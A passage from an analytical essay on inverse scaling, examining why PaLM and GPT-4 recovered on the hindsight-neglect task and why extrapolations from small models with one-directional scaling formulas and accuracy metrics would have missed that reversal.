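The evidence is harder to judge in other respects because OpenAI published so little of it. The report calls the predictions "very accurate" but omits the error figure, the fitted constants, and the small models' scores. It charts only one of the six buckets, covering about a seventh of HumanEval, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the other five. They also have to trust it about the timing, since it doesn't say where it registered the predictions. By comparison, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports an average error of 6 percentage points when predicting overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute.

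A smaller concern is that OpenAI found about 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. A large model might memorise solutions that small ones do not, which would raise its pass rate without making it better at programming. But GPT-4's score fell only from 67.0% to 65.6% when OpenAI excluded those problems, so the effect was probably minor.

A formula that predicts coding performance also may not work on other tasks. Hu and colleagues tried the same type of formula on eight tasks in which a model must pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, performance improved faster with scale than the formula allows. The other three were too hard for the smallest models to give usable measurements. The researchers also restricted their method to tasks that random guessing can't solve, which rules out two-option tests such as hindsight neglect.

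Even within HumanEval, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on an individual problem "may occasionally worsen with scale". An average can hide this. If 22 of the 23 problems in a bucket improve by 0.5 on the negative-log scale and the other gets worse by 1, the bucket's average still improves by 0.43, and the curve looks almost the same as if every problem had improved. An accurate forecast for a bucket therefore does not show that every problem in it followed the trend. In both of OpenAI's formulas, the average can only improve as compute grows, so neither can represent a reversal.

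## The recovery in PaLM and GPT-4, and what could explain it

In November 2022, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Wei and colleagues posted the first results showing that Google's PaLM had recovered on hindsight neglect. PaLM's model sizes, amounts of training text and compute are public, so outsiders can see what changed between the model that failed and the one that succeeded. OpenAI kept those figures secret for GPT-4, so any explanation of GPT-4's recovery has to rely partly on evidence from PaLM.

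### PaLM's four scores

Wei and colleagues ran four PaLM models on the Prize's dataset, using its exact prompts and scoring method:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (zettaFLOP) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 billion | 0.24 | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 780 billion | 37 | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 780 billion | 290 | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 780 billion | 2,530 | 88.3% |

As model size increases, accuracy falls from near chance to 20%, returns to near chance and then reaches 88%. The largest model got 137 more of the 315 items right than the next largest, which is far too many to be noise.

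Three of these models come from Google's original PaLM project. The researchers added the smallest, which was trained by the same procedure on only about a twentieth as much text. The results form a U only when this model is included, because the three original models' scores rise steadily, from an oddly low 20.0% to 44.8% and then 88.3%. The added model is both smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model and trained on less text, so either difference could explain the fall between them. The rise is easier to interpret, because the three original models were trained on the same amount of text and differ mainly in size. There is little doubt about the fall itself, since it also appears in models from Anthropic and DeepMind.

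An early version of the paper gave the 62-billion-parameter model's score on hindsight neglect as 29.0% instead of 44.8%. Jason Wei, the paper's first author, had accidentally swapped the model's results on hindsight neglect and NeQA, a Prize task made of negated questions, and noticed when he reran both. The hindsight-neglect scores still formed a U with the wrong figure, so the error hid NeQA's partial recovery but not the recovery on hindsight neglect. The dataset sizes support the correction, because 44.8% is 141 of the 315 hindsight-neglect items, while no whole number of NeQA's 300 items comes to 44.8%.

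Four models are too few to show where the curve turns. The second-smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, used about 150 times as much compute as the smallest, and the third used eight times as much as the second. The low point could be well below 20%, at a size nobody tested.

The recovery also doesn't seem to begin at a fixed amount of compute. PaLM's accuracy had recovered to 44.8% by 290 zettaFLOP, whereas McKenzie and colleagues found strong inverse scaling in Gopher and Chinchilla, whose largest models used 500 and 540 zettaFLOP. Chinchilla's largest model is also slightly bigger than the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and was trained on more text. Something else about the models, perhaps the content of their training data, must affect when the recovery begins. However, Chinchilla's next-largest model used only 8.7 zettaFLOP, so Chinchilla's accuracy could have reached its lowest point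 between those two models and already begun to rise.

The U also survived changes to the prompt. Wei and colleagues repeated the test twice with an extra solved item in front, once choosing the item at random for each question and once using the same item throughout:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Plus a random solved item | 53.0% | 21.3% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
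| Plus a fixed solved item | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |

Performance falls and then rises across the same four models in the same order each time, so the pattern doesn't depend on one exact wording of the prompt. But the evidence still comes from only one series of models from one company.

### Guessing, the outcome rule, the expected-value rule

Why would a model get worse at a task and then better? Wei and colleagues explain the recovery by adding a third stage to their account of the decline, in which the outcome rule is an easier distractor from the intended task:

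1. A small model guesses and scores about 50%.
2. A medium-sized model applies the outcome rule, and its score falls below 50%.
3. A large model ignores the outcome, applies the expected-value rule, and scores well above 50%.

A commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers' post on the second-round winners, compared a model at the middle stage to a child who has just discovered sarcasm. The child knows that sarcasm involves saying false things, but not which false things, and so communicates worse than before.

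A little algebra makes the account more concrete. Let *t* be the share of items that a model answers by the expected-value rule. Of the items that remain, let *d* be the share that it answers by the outcome rule, and suppose it guesses on the others. Then

accuracy = *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*)/2.

This is the earlier formula with *t* in place of *e* and (1 − *t*)*d* in place of *o*. The second term is the half of the guesses that turn out right.

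In stage one, *t* and *d* are both zero, so accuracy is 50%. In stage two, *d* rises while *t* stays near zero. If the 8-billion-parameter PaLM never used the expected-value rule, its score of 20% means (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.2, so *d* is 0.6. It would then have used the outcome rule on 60% of the items and guessed on the other 40%. In stage three, *t* rises. If the largest PaLM model never guessed, *d* is 1 and the second term disappears, so *t* equals the accuracy, about 0.88. The model would then have used the expected-value rule on 88% of the items and the outcome rule on the other 12%.

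Both calculations needed an assumption, because a single score can't determine two unknowns. Trying every possible value of *d* shows how much each score reveals:

| PaLM model | Accuracy | Possible values of *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 46.7% | 0 to 0.47 |
| 8B | 20.0% | 0 to 0.20 |
| 62B | 44.8% | 0 to 0.45 |
| 540B | 88.3% | 0.77 to 0.88 |

We can infer much more from the extreme scores than from the middle ones. The largest model must have used the expected-value rule, or some other rule with the same answers, on at least 77% of the items, whatever it did on the rest. The 62-billion-parameter model, which had a middle score, could have guessed on 90% of the items and used the outcome rule on the rest. It could equally have used the expected-value rule on 45% and the outcome rule on 55%.

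According to the three-stage account, the 1B and 62B models score about the same for different reasons. The 1B model is guessing, while the 62B model can apply two rules but doesn't reliably use the right one. Adding a randomly chosen solved item raised the 1B model's score by about 6 points, which could be chance, and the 62B model's by nearly 18. This is some evidence for the account, because an extra example can show a model which of two rules to use but does little for a model that is only guessing.

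All this is only an illustration. The formula assumes that a model uses one of the two rules or guesses on each item, but a real model might blend the rules or do something else. The formula would fit any score between 0% and 100%, so fitting PaLM's is no evidence for it.

### How strong is the three-stage account?

Wei and colleagues did not investigate experimentally how or why U-shaped scaling occurs, so their explanation is speculative. They also leave open what changes between the second and third stages. Perhaps the larger model has become able to work out whether a bet is worth taking, or perhaps the smaller model could already do that and the larger one is better at recognising that the question calls for it.

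McKenzie and colleagues favour an explanation closer to the second possibility. They classify hindsight neglect under misleading examples, separately from tasks with a built-in distractor, and suggest that a capable enough model can infer the task from the instructions and depend less on the examples. The 62B model's gain from one extra item supports this view. A single solved bet is unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, so at least some of its earlier mistakes probably came from applying the wrong rule. The largest model did slightly worse with the extra item, which suggests that it no longer depended on the hint.

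The 8B model is harder to diagnose. The extra item didn't help it, which could mean that it couldn't evaluate the bets, or that it could but had a strong bias toward the outcome rule.

One way to tell the two apart would be to leave the results out of the prompt. The model would read about the odds and the sums, then say whether playing is the right decision. The outcome rule can't produce an answer without a win or loss. If the 8B model did well on this version, it would have had the ability all along, whereas if it stayed at 50%, it probably lacked it. Wei and colleagues considered a related test, measuring the distractor task on its own, but thought it would be imperfect because the two tasks might help each other as well as compete, so performance on one alone might not show what happens when both are present. They left the question to later work.

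A more serious weakness is that the account fits almost any result. The researchers proposed a distractor for all eleven Prize tasks. With the largest PaLM model included, six tasks were U-shaped, four still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout. The four are still compatible with the account, since they may recover in larger models. But without a way to measure in advance how hard each distractor is to ignore, no PaLM result could have counted against the account.

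McKenzie and colleagues' classification does slightly better. They thought that misleading examples and distractor tasks were both consistent with a later recovery, but that the trend was harder to predict where a model has to override something it memorised or imitates from its training data. The largest PaLM model beat the smallest on only three of the eleven tasks: hindsight neglect, an algebra task with repetitive examples, and a task about rounding to significant figures. All three belong to the categories where they expected recovery to be possible. But two other tasks in those categories showed no real recovery in PaLM, and the organisers already knew PaLM's results when they wrote, so they noticed this pattern after the fact.

 

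The three stages therefore describe hindsight neglect well, but not necessarily the other tasks. It is still unknown what causes a model to switch from one rule to the other.

### GPT-4's score

After the decline from ada to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 scores about 100% on OpenAI's chart. The text of OpenAI's report gives no figures, but McKenzie and colleagues also put GPT-4's result at 100%. In the formula above, a perfect score means that *t* is 1 and the model used the expected-value rule, or an equivalent, on every item. If OpenAI tested GPT-4 on all 315 items in the dataset and it made no mistakes, its underlying error rate on bets of this kind is probably below 1%.

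The jump is harder to interpret because the chart has no bar for the largest GPT-3 model and goes from curie straight to GPT-3.5, a later product. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-4 had to answer Y or N immediately, as the Prize's protocol requires. That could matter because PaLM did better on this task when it wrote out its reasoning first.

The charts can't establish whether PaLM recovered more gradually than GPT-4, though it appears to have. PaLM's chart includes a model partway through the recovery, at 44.8%. OpenAI's shows no model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a gradual improvement between them would look the same as a sudden jump.

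### GPT-4 on the other Prize tasks

OpenAI published a chart for only one of the eleven winning tasks. It also sent the Prize's organisers results on five others, for both GPT-4 and an early version tuned with RLHF. McKenzie and colleagues received these privately, with no further details about either model, and described them as follows:

| Task | What the model has to do | Largest PaLM model | GPT-4 |
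|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | judge whether a logical deduction is valid | 76.0% | near-perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra | solve an equation after examples with repeated answers | 90.6% | near-perfect |
| Into the Unknown | pick the fact that would help answer a question | 36.7% | good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | break a repeating pattern when told to | 0.1% | mixed |
| Memo Trap | give a famous quotation a new ending | 40.2% | below chance |

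GPT-4 improved on three of the five tasks. The improvement on Modus Tollens is weak evidence of better logical reasoning, because the correct answer to every item is "Yes" and a model can score 100% by always giving that answer. The smallest PaLM model scored 100% on it. The improvement on Into the Unknown is more impressive, because PaLM's accuracy had fallen to about 36% and stayed there.

Memo Trap showed no such recovery. A typical item asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". GPT-4 chose the familiar ending so often that it was less accurate than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to larger models memorising common phrases more strongly and being less able to depart from them. On that view, better text prediction lowers accuracy on this task, though it helps on others.

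So the reversal was not general, though OpenAI's phrase "reverses this trend" could be read as covering all of the Prize's tasks. Counting hindsight neglect, there are results for six of the eleven tasks: four good, one mixed and one bad. There are no published scores for the other five, but McKenzie and colleagues give one example of a failure, in which GPT-4 was supposed to copy text exactly but corrected a spelling mistake.

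One commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize* already saw the PaLM results as "resolving inverse scaling", and thought the phenomenon now mattered mainly as a warning about extrapolation. Wei and colleagues were more cautious, pointing out that even on U-shaped tasks the largest model was often no better than the smallest, and that some of its scores were near chance or worse. GPT-4's result on Memo Trap suggests that their caution was justified.

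### Scale or a different way of training

GPT-4 differs from its predecessors in more than size, so its jump on hindsight neglect has several possible causes. The most obvious is scale, which PaLM shows can be enough. Google trained the 8-billion- and 540-billion-parameter PaLM models on the same amount of text, and the larger model's accuracy was 68 points higher. PaLM's largest model used 2,530 zettaFLOP of compute, while no other tested series with public compute figures went beyond about 560. If GPT-4 used at least as much compute as PaLM, which is likely but unconfirmed, it may also have reached the third stage through scale alone.

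The organisers were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same model series as its predecessors, which weakens that argument by analogy. OpenAI had rebuilt its training system since GPT-3. GPT-4 can also take images as input, and OpenAI trained it partly on data licensed from other companies.

OpenAI added material from the training sets of MATH and GSM-8K, two collections of mathematics problems, to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning. Working out an expected value takes two multiplications and a sum, about the same level of arithmetic as GSM-8K's grade-school questions. Practice on such problems could plausibly make a model more likely to calculate when a story contains numbers. However, the added text was a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI doesn't report how the model would have performed without it.

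OpenAI was well placed to separate the effects of scale and training method, because it had already trained much smaller models by GPT-4's method to forecast GPT-4's loss and coding scores. If the larger of those models had also failed at hindsight neglect, scale would be the natural explanation for GPT-4's success, since little else differed. If none of them had scored below chance, the new method would be a more likely explanation, though the decline might also have begun at a size between theirs and GPT-4's. OpenAI published no hindsight-neglect scores for these models and compared GPT-4 with its older products instead.

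### Tuning with human feedback

RLHF is a plausible cause of the recovery because performance on hindsight neglect depends heavily on how a model interprets the question. Rewarding a model for answering what people meant to ask might well train it to treat "the right decision" as a question about the odds, not the result.

PaLM shows that a base model can recover without RLHF. According to a commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, Wei confirmed that the paper used the original PaLM, not one of its further-trained versions. GPT-4's recovery could still have come from RLHF, if OpenAI tested a model that had been through it.

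OpenAI's comparison of the base and tuned models is evidence against a large effect from tuning, though not decisive. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams, and the tuned model averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this is noise, since many of the exams have only 30 to 60 questions, but a similar average doesn't guarantee a similar score on any one test.

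TruthfulQA is a closer parallel, because larger models had also done worse on it. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test, but RLHF then improved its score by a large amount.

The five privately shared results point the other way. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra with and without RLHF, and badly on Memo Trap with and without it, so RLHF didn't turn failure into success on any of these four tasks. McKenzie and colleagues also tested a series of Anthropic models tuned with RLHF, and they report strong inverse scaling on hindsight neglect for Anthropic's models. So RLHF was apparently not enough to produce a recovery at 52 billion parameters. This evidence makes it more likely than not that the base version of GPT-4 would also have done well on hindsight neglect, but its score, which would have settled the question,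 wasn't published.

### Could GPT-4 have seen the task?

A model can score well on a test without having learned the skill if it saw the questions and answers during training. For hindsight neglect, this is unlikely to have happened in the text-prediction stage, because the vast majority of GPT-4's training text predates September 2021 and the Prize opened in June 2022. GPT-4 finished training that August, before the organisers announced the first-round winners in September.

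This defence has a few gaps. OpenAI says that the original training data and the later tuning data include a small amount of more recent material. Tuning continued long after August 2022, and some of the exam results come from a version of GPT-4 dated 1 March 2023, by which time the dataset was public. OpenAI thought its tuning data was unlikely to contain any particular exam question, because it was much smaller than the original training data, but did not check. Since every entry to the Prize had to include results from GPT-3, the task's author must have sent the questions through OpenAI's service before anyone else saw them, though OpenAI has not said that it trained on them.

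OpenAI also reports that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 language-model tests, accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. The leak shows that OpenAI's precautions could fail, though it doesn't imply that hindsight neglect got in too.

To check its exams and main benchmarks for overlap with the training data, OpenAI searched that data for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each question. It published no such check for hindsight neglect, and the method would be hard to use there. The bets share a template, so a match might reflect only the standard wording, and a copy with different names and sums could escape detection.

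A commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize* suggested that OpenAI might have deliberately trained GPT-4 not to make such mistakes, and proposed that future contests keep half of their tasks secret.

The best evidence against both kinds of exposure comes from the other Prize tasks. The five privately shared results are all for tasks that won in the second round, which the organisers released only after the contest closed in October 2022. GPT-4 had finished its main training by then, so it was very unlikely to have seen these tasks, yet the version without RLHF did well on three of them. Deliberate training on the Prize's tasks also fits poorly with the result on Memo Trap, where GPT-4 did worse than the models it replaced. However, the organisers had results only for an early tuned version, so they can't rule out that OpenAI targeted such failures later.

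Exposure is therefore the weakest of the four explanations, and would become more plausible only if OpenAI tested a late, tuned version. Scale is the best supported, because only scale has produced the same recovery in a model whose training is public. The changes in training method are the hardest to rule out, because OpenAI made them at the same time as it increased scale and has published nothing that separates their effects.

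### Testing it again

A simple check on memorisation would be to test the model on new bets that keep the template but change the names and sums. Outsiders can no longer run this test on GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard API, the service through which developers send requests to its models. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from the API on 23 October 2026, and its documentation says that models it has shut down no longer accept requests there.

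Newer models are only a partial substitute. Most of the reasoning models tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* had near-perfect scores on the task, but the dataset had been public for more than two years by 2025, so they had far more opportunity to learn it than GPT-4 did. There appear to be no published hindsight-neglect scores for the leading models of 2026, or for any recent series of models that differ mainly in size. OpenAI could still supply the most useful missing evidence if it has kept the base version of GPT-4 and the small models trained alongside it.

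## Why extrapolating from small runs did not show the reversal

According to the published record, OpenAI never extrapolated from its small models to forecast GPT-4's score on hindsight neglect. The dates suggest it couldn't have done so before training began, and PaLM's scores suggest a forecast would have been badly wrong.

### Whether OpenAI could have made a forecast

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
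| 27 June 2022 | The Inverse Scaling Prize opens |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training |
| 27 August 2022 | The Prize's first round closes |
| September 2022 | The organisers announce the first-round winners, including hindsight neglect |
| November 2022 | Wei and colleagues post PaLM's recovery |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and its hindsight-neglect chart |

OpenAI based its HumanEval predictions only on information available before GPT-4's training began. To make a comparable forecast for hindsight neglect, it would have needed the dataset before then. OpenAI has not said when training began, but a run of that size takes months, so it very probably started before the Prize opened in June.

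OpenAI could hardly have made a forecast during training either. The organisers released the winning datasets with *Inverse Scaling Prize*, their post on the first-round winners, which came out after the round had closed. OpenAI gives only the month in which training ended, so the run may have finished shortly before or after the contest deadline, but the dataset became public too late in either case.

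From September on, OpenAI could have run the test retrospectively. It had the dataset, GPT-4 and presumably still the small models, so it could have extrapolated from the small models' scores and compared the result with GPT-4's score. This would have been a fair test of the method, though not a prediction, provided that nobody chose the curve after seeing GPT-4's score. OpenAI reports no such test, so the best way to judge what it would have found is to examine the method and try it on PaLM.

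### Formulas that move in one direction

Neither OpenAI's formula for loss nor its formula for coding can produce a curve that falls and then rises, whatever constants are chosen. The loss formula, aC^b + c, has the slope abC^(b−1). Compute, C, is always positive, so the sign of the slope depends only on a and b, which are the same at every scale. The coding formula, αC^(−k), has the slope −kαC^(−k−1), which is negative at every scale because α and k are positive.

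A forecaster could fit the coding formula to a task on which larger models do worse by letting k be negative. With PaLM's accuracy in place of the pass rate, the negative logarithm is 0.76 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.61 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A curve through those two points has k ≈ −0.15 and reaches 3.0 at the compute of the 540-billion-parameter model. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 5%, but the model scored 88.3%.

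Such a curve always fits two points perfectly, so the forecaster would have seen no sign of a problem in the fit. With OpenAI's stricter version, which requires k to be positive, the forecaster would at least have seen the fit fail, because no curve of that kind gets worse from the first point to the second.

The rigid formula was a reasonable choice because loss falls steadily with compute in well-run training. A formula with few constants is also less likely to fit noise in the small runs and then magnify it when extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute. More constants would let the curve bend, but estimating them would require more data. OpenAI's forecasts were accurate partly because its formulas excluded the kind of reversal seen on hindsight neglect.

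### What the choice of problems guaranteed

OpenAI applied its power law for coding performance only to problems that every small model in the fit solved at least once. It hypothesised that the law holds for all of HumanEval but couldn't check this for the hardest problems.

Besides avoiding the logarithm of zero, this restriction meant that OpenAI was extrapolating an ability its small models already had to a slight degree. A model that produces a working Python function once in a thousand attempts has some ability to solve that problem, because random text almost never passes the tests.

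Hindsight neglect would pass the same filter even if the model were guessing. A model that answers Y or N at random gets each item right half the time, so a few attempts are enough to get every item right at least once. The filter therefore can't distinguish a model with a weak ability to judge bets from one with none.

Sorting the items by difficulty, as OpenAI did for HumanEval, would fail in a similar way. If a small model tended to answer Y, every item whose correct answer is Y would look easy and the rest would look hard. The difficulty buckets would then reflect the model's bias toward Y rather than anything about the bets.

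The Prize's organisers had sought out tasks on which larger models do worse. A forecasting method could fail on these tasks and still work on nearly every ordinary one. The hindsight-neglect result is therefore good evidence that one-directional formulas can fail badly, but it doesn't show much about how often they do.

### How loss can fall while accuracy turns

The loss forecast would have revealed the reversal indirectly if models with the same loss always judged bets the same way.

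Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. Suppose that one token in a million is an answer to a question like David's, and that a larger model raises its probability for the right answer from 20% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 1.61 to 0.11, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000015, which is too small a change for any forecast of average loss to detect.

Measuring loss only on the answers wouldn't solve the problem either. We can see why by comparing three hypothetical models on a hindsight-neglect prompt, which contains ten solved bets and one test question. The first model gives Y and N equal probability throughout. The second gives 95% to the outcome rule's answer, and the third gives 95% to the expected-value rule's answer. For simplicity, the second and third apply their rules from the first bet onward.

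| Model | Penalty per solved bet | Penalty on test question | Average over all eleven | Accuracy on test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Outcome rule | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.32 | 0% |
| Expected-value rule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |

The average penalty falls at each step, while accuracy on the test question drops from 50% to 0% and then rises to 100%. Learning the outcome rule improves ten predictions and worsens one, so it helps a text predictor overall, but the Prize scored only the prediction that gets worse.

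If the text contained only bets whose outcomes matched their odds, the second and third models would have the same loss. Lucky wins and unlucky losses in the text would give a model that uses the expected-value rule a lower loss, but how much lower depends on how common they are. Two models with equal loss on a large corpus could therefore apply different rules to David's bet, so an accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss was compatible with almost any score on hindsight neglect.

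### The PaLM forecast, worked through

Even a formula that allowed for a reversal could have predicted this one only if some of the small models were large enough to show it. PaLM's published compute figures make it possible to check whether any would have been large enough.

Suppose Google had tried to forecast its largest PaLM model's score using only models trained with at most a thousandth of that model's compute, the limit OpenAI used for its coding forecast. The largest model took about 2,530 zettaFLOP, so the limit would be about 2.5 zettaFLOP. Of the three smaller models that Wei and colleagues tested, only the 1-billion-parameter model, at 0.24 zettaFLOP, falls under it. It scored 46.7%, close enough to 50% to be explained by guessing. One score doesn't define a trend, and the natural forecast would have been that the largest model would also score about 50%.

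Relaxing the limit allows a straight line through two or more scores, with accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute:

| Models in the fit | Largest one's share of full compute | Forecast for 540B |
|---|---|---|
| 1B and 8B | 1/68 | −2%, in effect 0% |
| 1B and 62B | 1/9 | 44% |
| 1B, 8B and 62B | 1/9 | 31% |
| 8B and 62B | 1/9 | 71% |
| Actual score | | 88.3% |

The first line falls by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, from 46.7% to 20.0% and, when extended, to slightly below zero. A forecaster who predicted chance-level accuracy would have been wrong by about 38 points. One who spent far more on the 8-billion-parameter model and extended the trend would have been wrong by 88 points. Including the larger model made the forecast worse because that model was close to the bottom of the U-shaped curve.

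The upturn first appears in the 62-billion-parameter model, at about a ninth of full compute. A researcher who compared only that model and the smallest one would have seen two similar scores and missed the U-shaped trend.

Only the last fit in the table extrapolates upward, because it leaves out the smallest model. That makes sense in hindsight, since the smallest model was probably guessing. But before seeing the largest model's score, a forecaster would have needed a reason to leave it out, and could have argued just as easily that the 8-billion-parameter model was the outlier.

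### The same calculation for GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 21,000 zettaFLOP. If that is roughly right, the small models used to forecast coding performance were trained with at most 21 zettaFLOP, and those used to forecast loss with at most 2.1 zettaFLOP.

In the series that the Prize tested, accuracy began to fall noticeably at about 10 zettaFLOP. The models used to forecast GPT-4's loss would therefore have scored near chance, and the largest of those used to forecast its coding performance might have shown the start of the decline. From these results, OpenAI would have predicted that accuracy would either stay at about 50% or fall, but GPT-4 scored about 100%.

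The conclusion doesn't depend much on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 would have had to use 290,000 zettaFLOP, about 14 times that estimate, for a run with a thousandth of its compute to reach 290 zettaFLOP, where PaLM had partly recovered. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that even most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 100,000 zettaFLOP.

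The assumption that GPT-4's series would have reversed at about the same compute as PaLM's is less certain. Better data or training methods could make the reversal appear in smaller models, and it already comes at different points in the existing series. OpenAI's small runs would have shown a partial recovery like PaLM's only if it had come at less than a tenth of the compute PaLM needed. That is possible, but nothing OpenAI published suggests it.

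### What small models' scores leave undetermined

The two-rule formula shows why more small models wouldn't necessarily have helped. In it, *t* is the share of items a model answers by the expected-value rule, and *d* is the share of the remaining items it answers by the outcome rule.

If small models can't yet judge bets by expected value, *t* is close to zero and a forecaster can work out *d* from their scores. For PaLM, *d* rises from 0.07 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.6 in the 8-billion-parameter model. If that trend continued, *d* would reach its maximum of 1 and accuracy would fall to 0%.

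The forecaster has no comparable trend for *t*. When a model is otherwise guessing, a rise in *t* from 0 to 0.05 adds only 2.5 points to its accuracy, which is less than the standard error on 315 items. A simultaneous rise in *d* can also cancel the gain. A model with *t* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.11 scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

At large scale, *t* matters most because it equals the accuracy of a model that has stopped guessing. The largest model could score 0%, 50% or 88%, depending on a quantity too small to measure in the small runs. A forecaster can estimate from the small runs how fast models are learning the wrong rule, but not when they will start using the right one.

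This argument relies on the three-stage account. If small models already used the expected-value rule to some extent, a test that isolated that rule might have shown *t* growing. The Prize's accuracy score can't show this growth because it combines the two rules.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The way a multiple-choice score is calculated also weakens its relationship with compute. This affects hindsight neglect as well as ordinary multiple-choice tests, on which larger models usually do better. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how it happens in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

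They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the models' scores correlated with training compute, and repeated this at successive steps in the calculation:

1. They started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
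2. They then rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options totalled 100%. Only about 40% of questions still had a correlation that high.
3. Finally, they marked each question right or wrong according to which option had the highest probability. This weakened the correlations further.

Most of the loss of predictability on ARC Challenge comes at the second step, where the calculation begins to include the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 1%, with the rest spread over other words. A larger model gives the right answer 20% and the wrong one 30%. The probability of the right answer has risen tenfold, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change.

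Something similar could happen on hindsight neglect as models learn that the answer should be Y or N. If a model moves probability from irrelevant words to both letters, its probability for the correct letter can rise even as the wrong letter's lead grows. The effect is probably modest here, though, because the ten solved examples make the format obvious. Once Y and N together take nearly all the probability, any gain for one is a loss for the other, and the main uncertainty is which letter will get more.

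### Whether a smoother metric would have been enough

The reversal may not have shown up in extrapolations because they used accuracy as the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues mention earlier findings that apparently sudden changes in ability can result from the choice of metric. Accuracy is especially prone to this because it doesn't reflect how confident the model is in each answer. If the probability of every correct answer rises from 49% to 51%, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%, but a metric based on the probabilities would change by two percentage points.

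A smoother metric might therefore make GPT-4's jump look less abrupt, and might also show forecasters a gradual shift in probability before any answers changed. Both would be useful, but the trend would still change direction.

The Brier score, a common smooth metric, gets worse and then better, just as accuracy does. Schaeffer and colleagues define it as the sum, over the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. With two options, a model that gives each 50% scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. One that gives the correct answer only 20% scores 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, and one that gives it 88% scores about 0.03.

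The bend could disappear only if a model's confidence varied in a contrived way. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM got 20% of the items right. Its average probability for the correct answer could in theory have been almost 60%, if it gave that answer 100% whenever it was right and just under 50% whenever it was wrong. A model that systematically follows the outcome rule is unlikely to behave like that.

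Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the Brier score did little to restore predictability on ordinary benchmarks. It uses the same rescaled probabilities as accuracy, so it depends on the wrong options in the same way. They suggest that researchers may also be able to find scaling laws for the incorrect answers. For hindsight neglect, such a law would have to describe how models start following the outcome rule and then stop, so the forecaster would still need to predict the reversal.

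### When the metric changes the direction

The choice of metric can also determine whether larger or more capable models appear to improve. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found this in *Is Capability a Liability?*, where they asked language models to forecast quantities such as a player's treasury in a computer strategy game.

The models gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for each future value. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures error across the whole range of possible values. They also used the Brier score, which measures error at one threshold, such as whether the treasury would be larger than before.

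Suppose a model gives a high probability that a treasury of 100 coins will grow, with a median forecast of 400 and a 90th percentile of 5,000. If the treasury reaches only 150, the model's Brier score is good because it correctly predicted a total above 100. Its continuous score is poor because so much of its forecast was far too high.

At the longest horizon, models with greater general capability tended to be less accurate under the continuous score (rank correlation −0.42) but more accurate under the Brier score (+0.45). The correlation also changed sign when Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the same percentile forecasts, so the difference did not come from asking the question in another form.

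The models also made an extrapolation error. More capable models projected rapid growth further upward, so their forecasts were worse when the growth stopped. The correlation between capability and forecasting performance was −0.62 on simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, but +0.61 on series that grew linearly before a similar fall. When forecasting Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave median values about seven million times too high.

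Merrill and colleagues found the same kind of conflict as in the eleven-answer example, where the average penalty improves while accuracy on the test question collapses. Their results differ from hindsight neglect because they mostly compared models by an index of general capability instead of training compute, and the trend changed sign with the metric rather than at some larger scale. A forecaster with a reliable trend in one metric can't assume that another metric will move the same way.

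### The 2026 dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much can be learned from a model's loss about what the model can do. The disagreement arose over a proposal to use loss as a measure for setting limits on AI development.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and stay within them until they could understand and monitor their models better.

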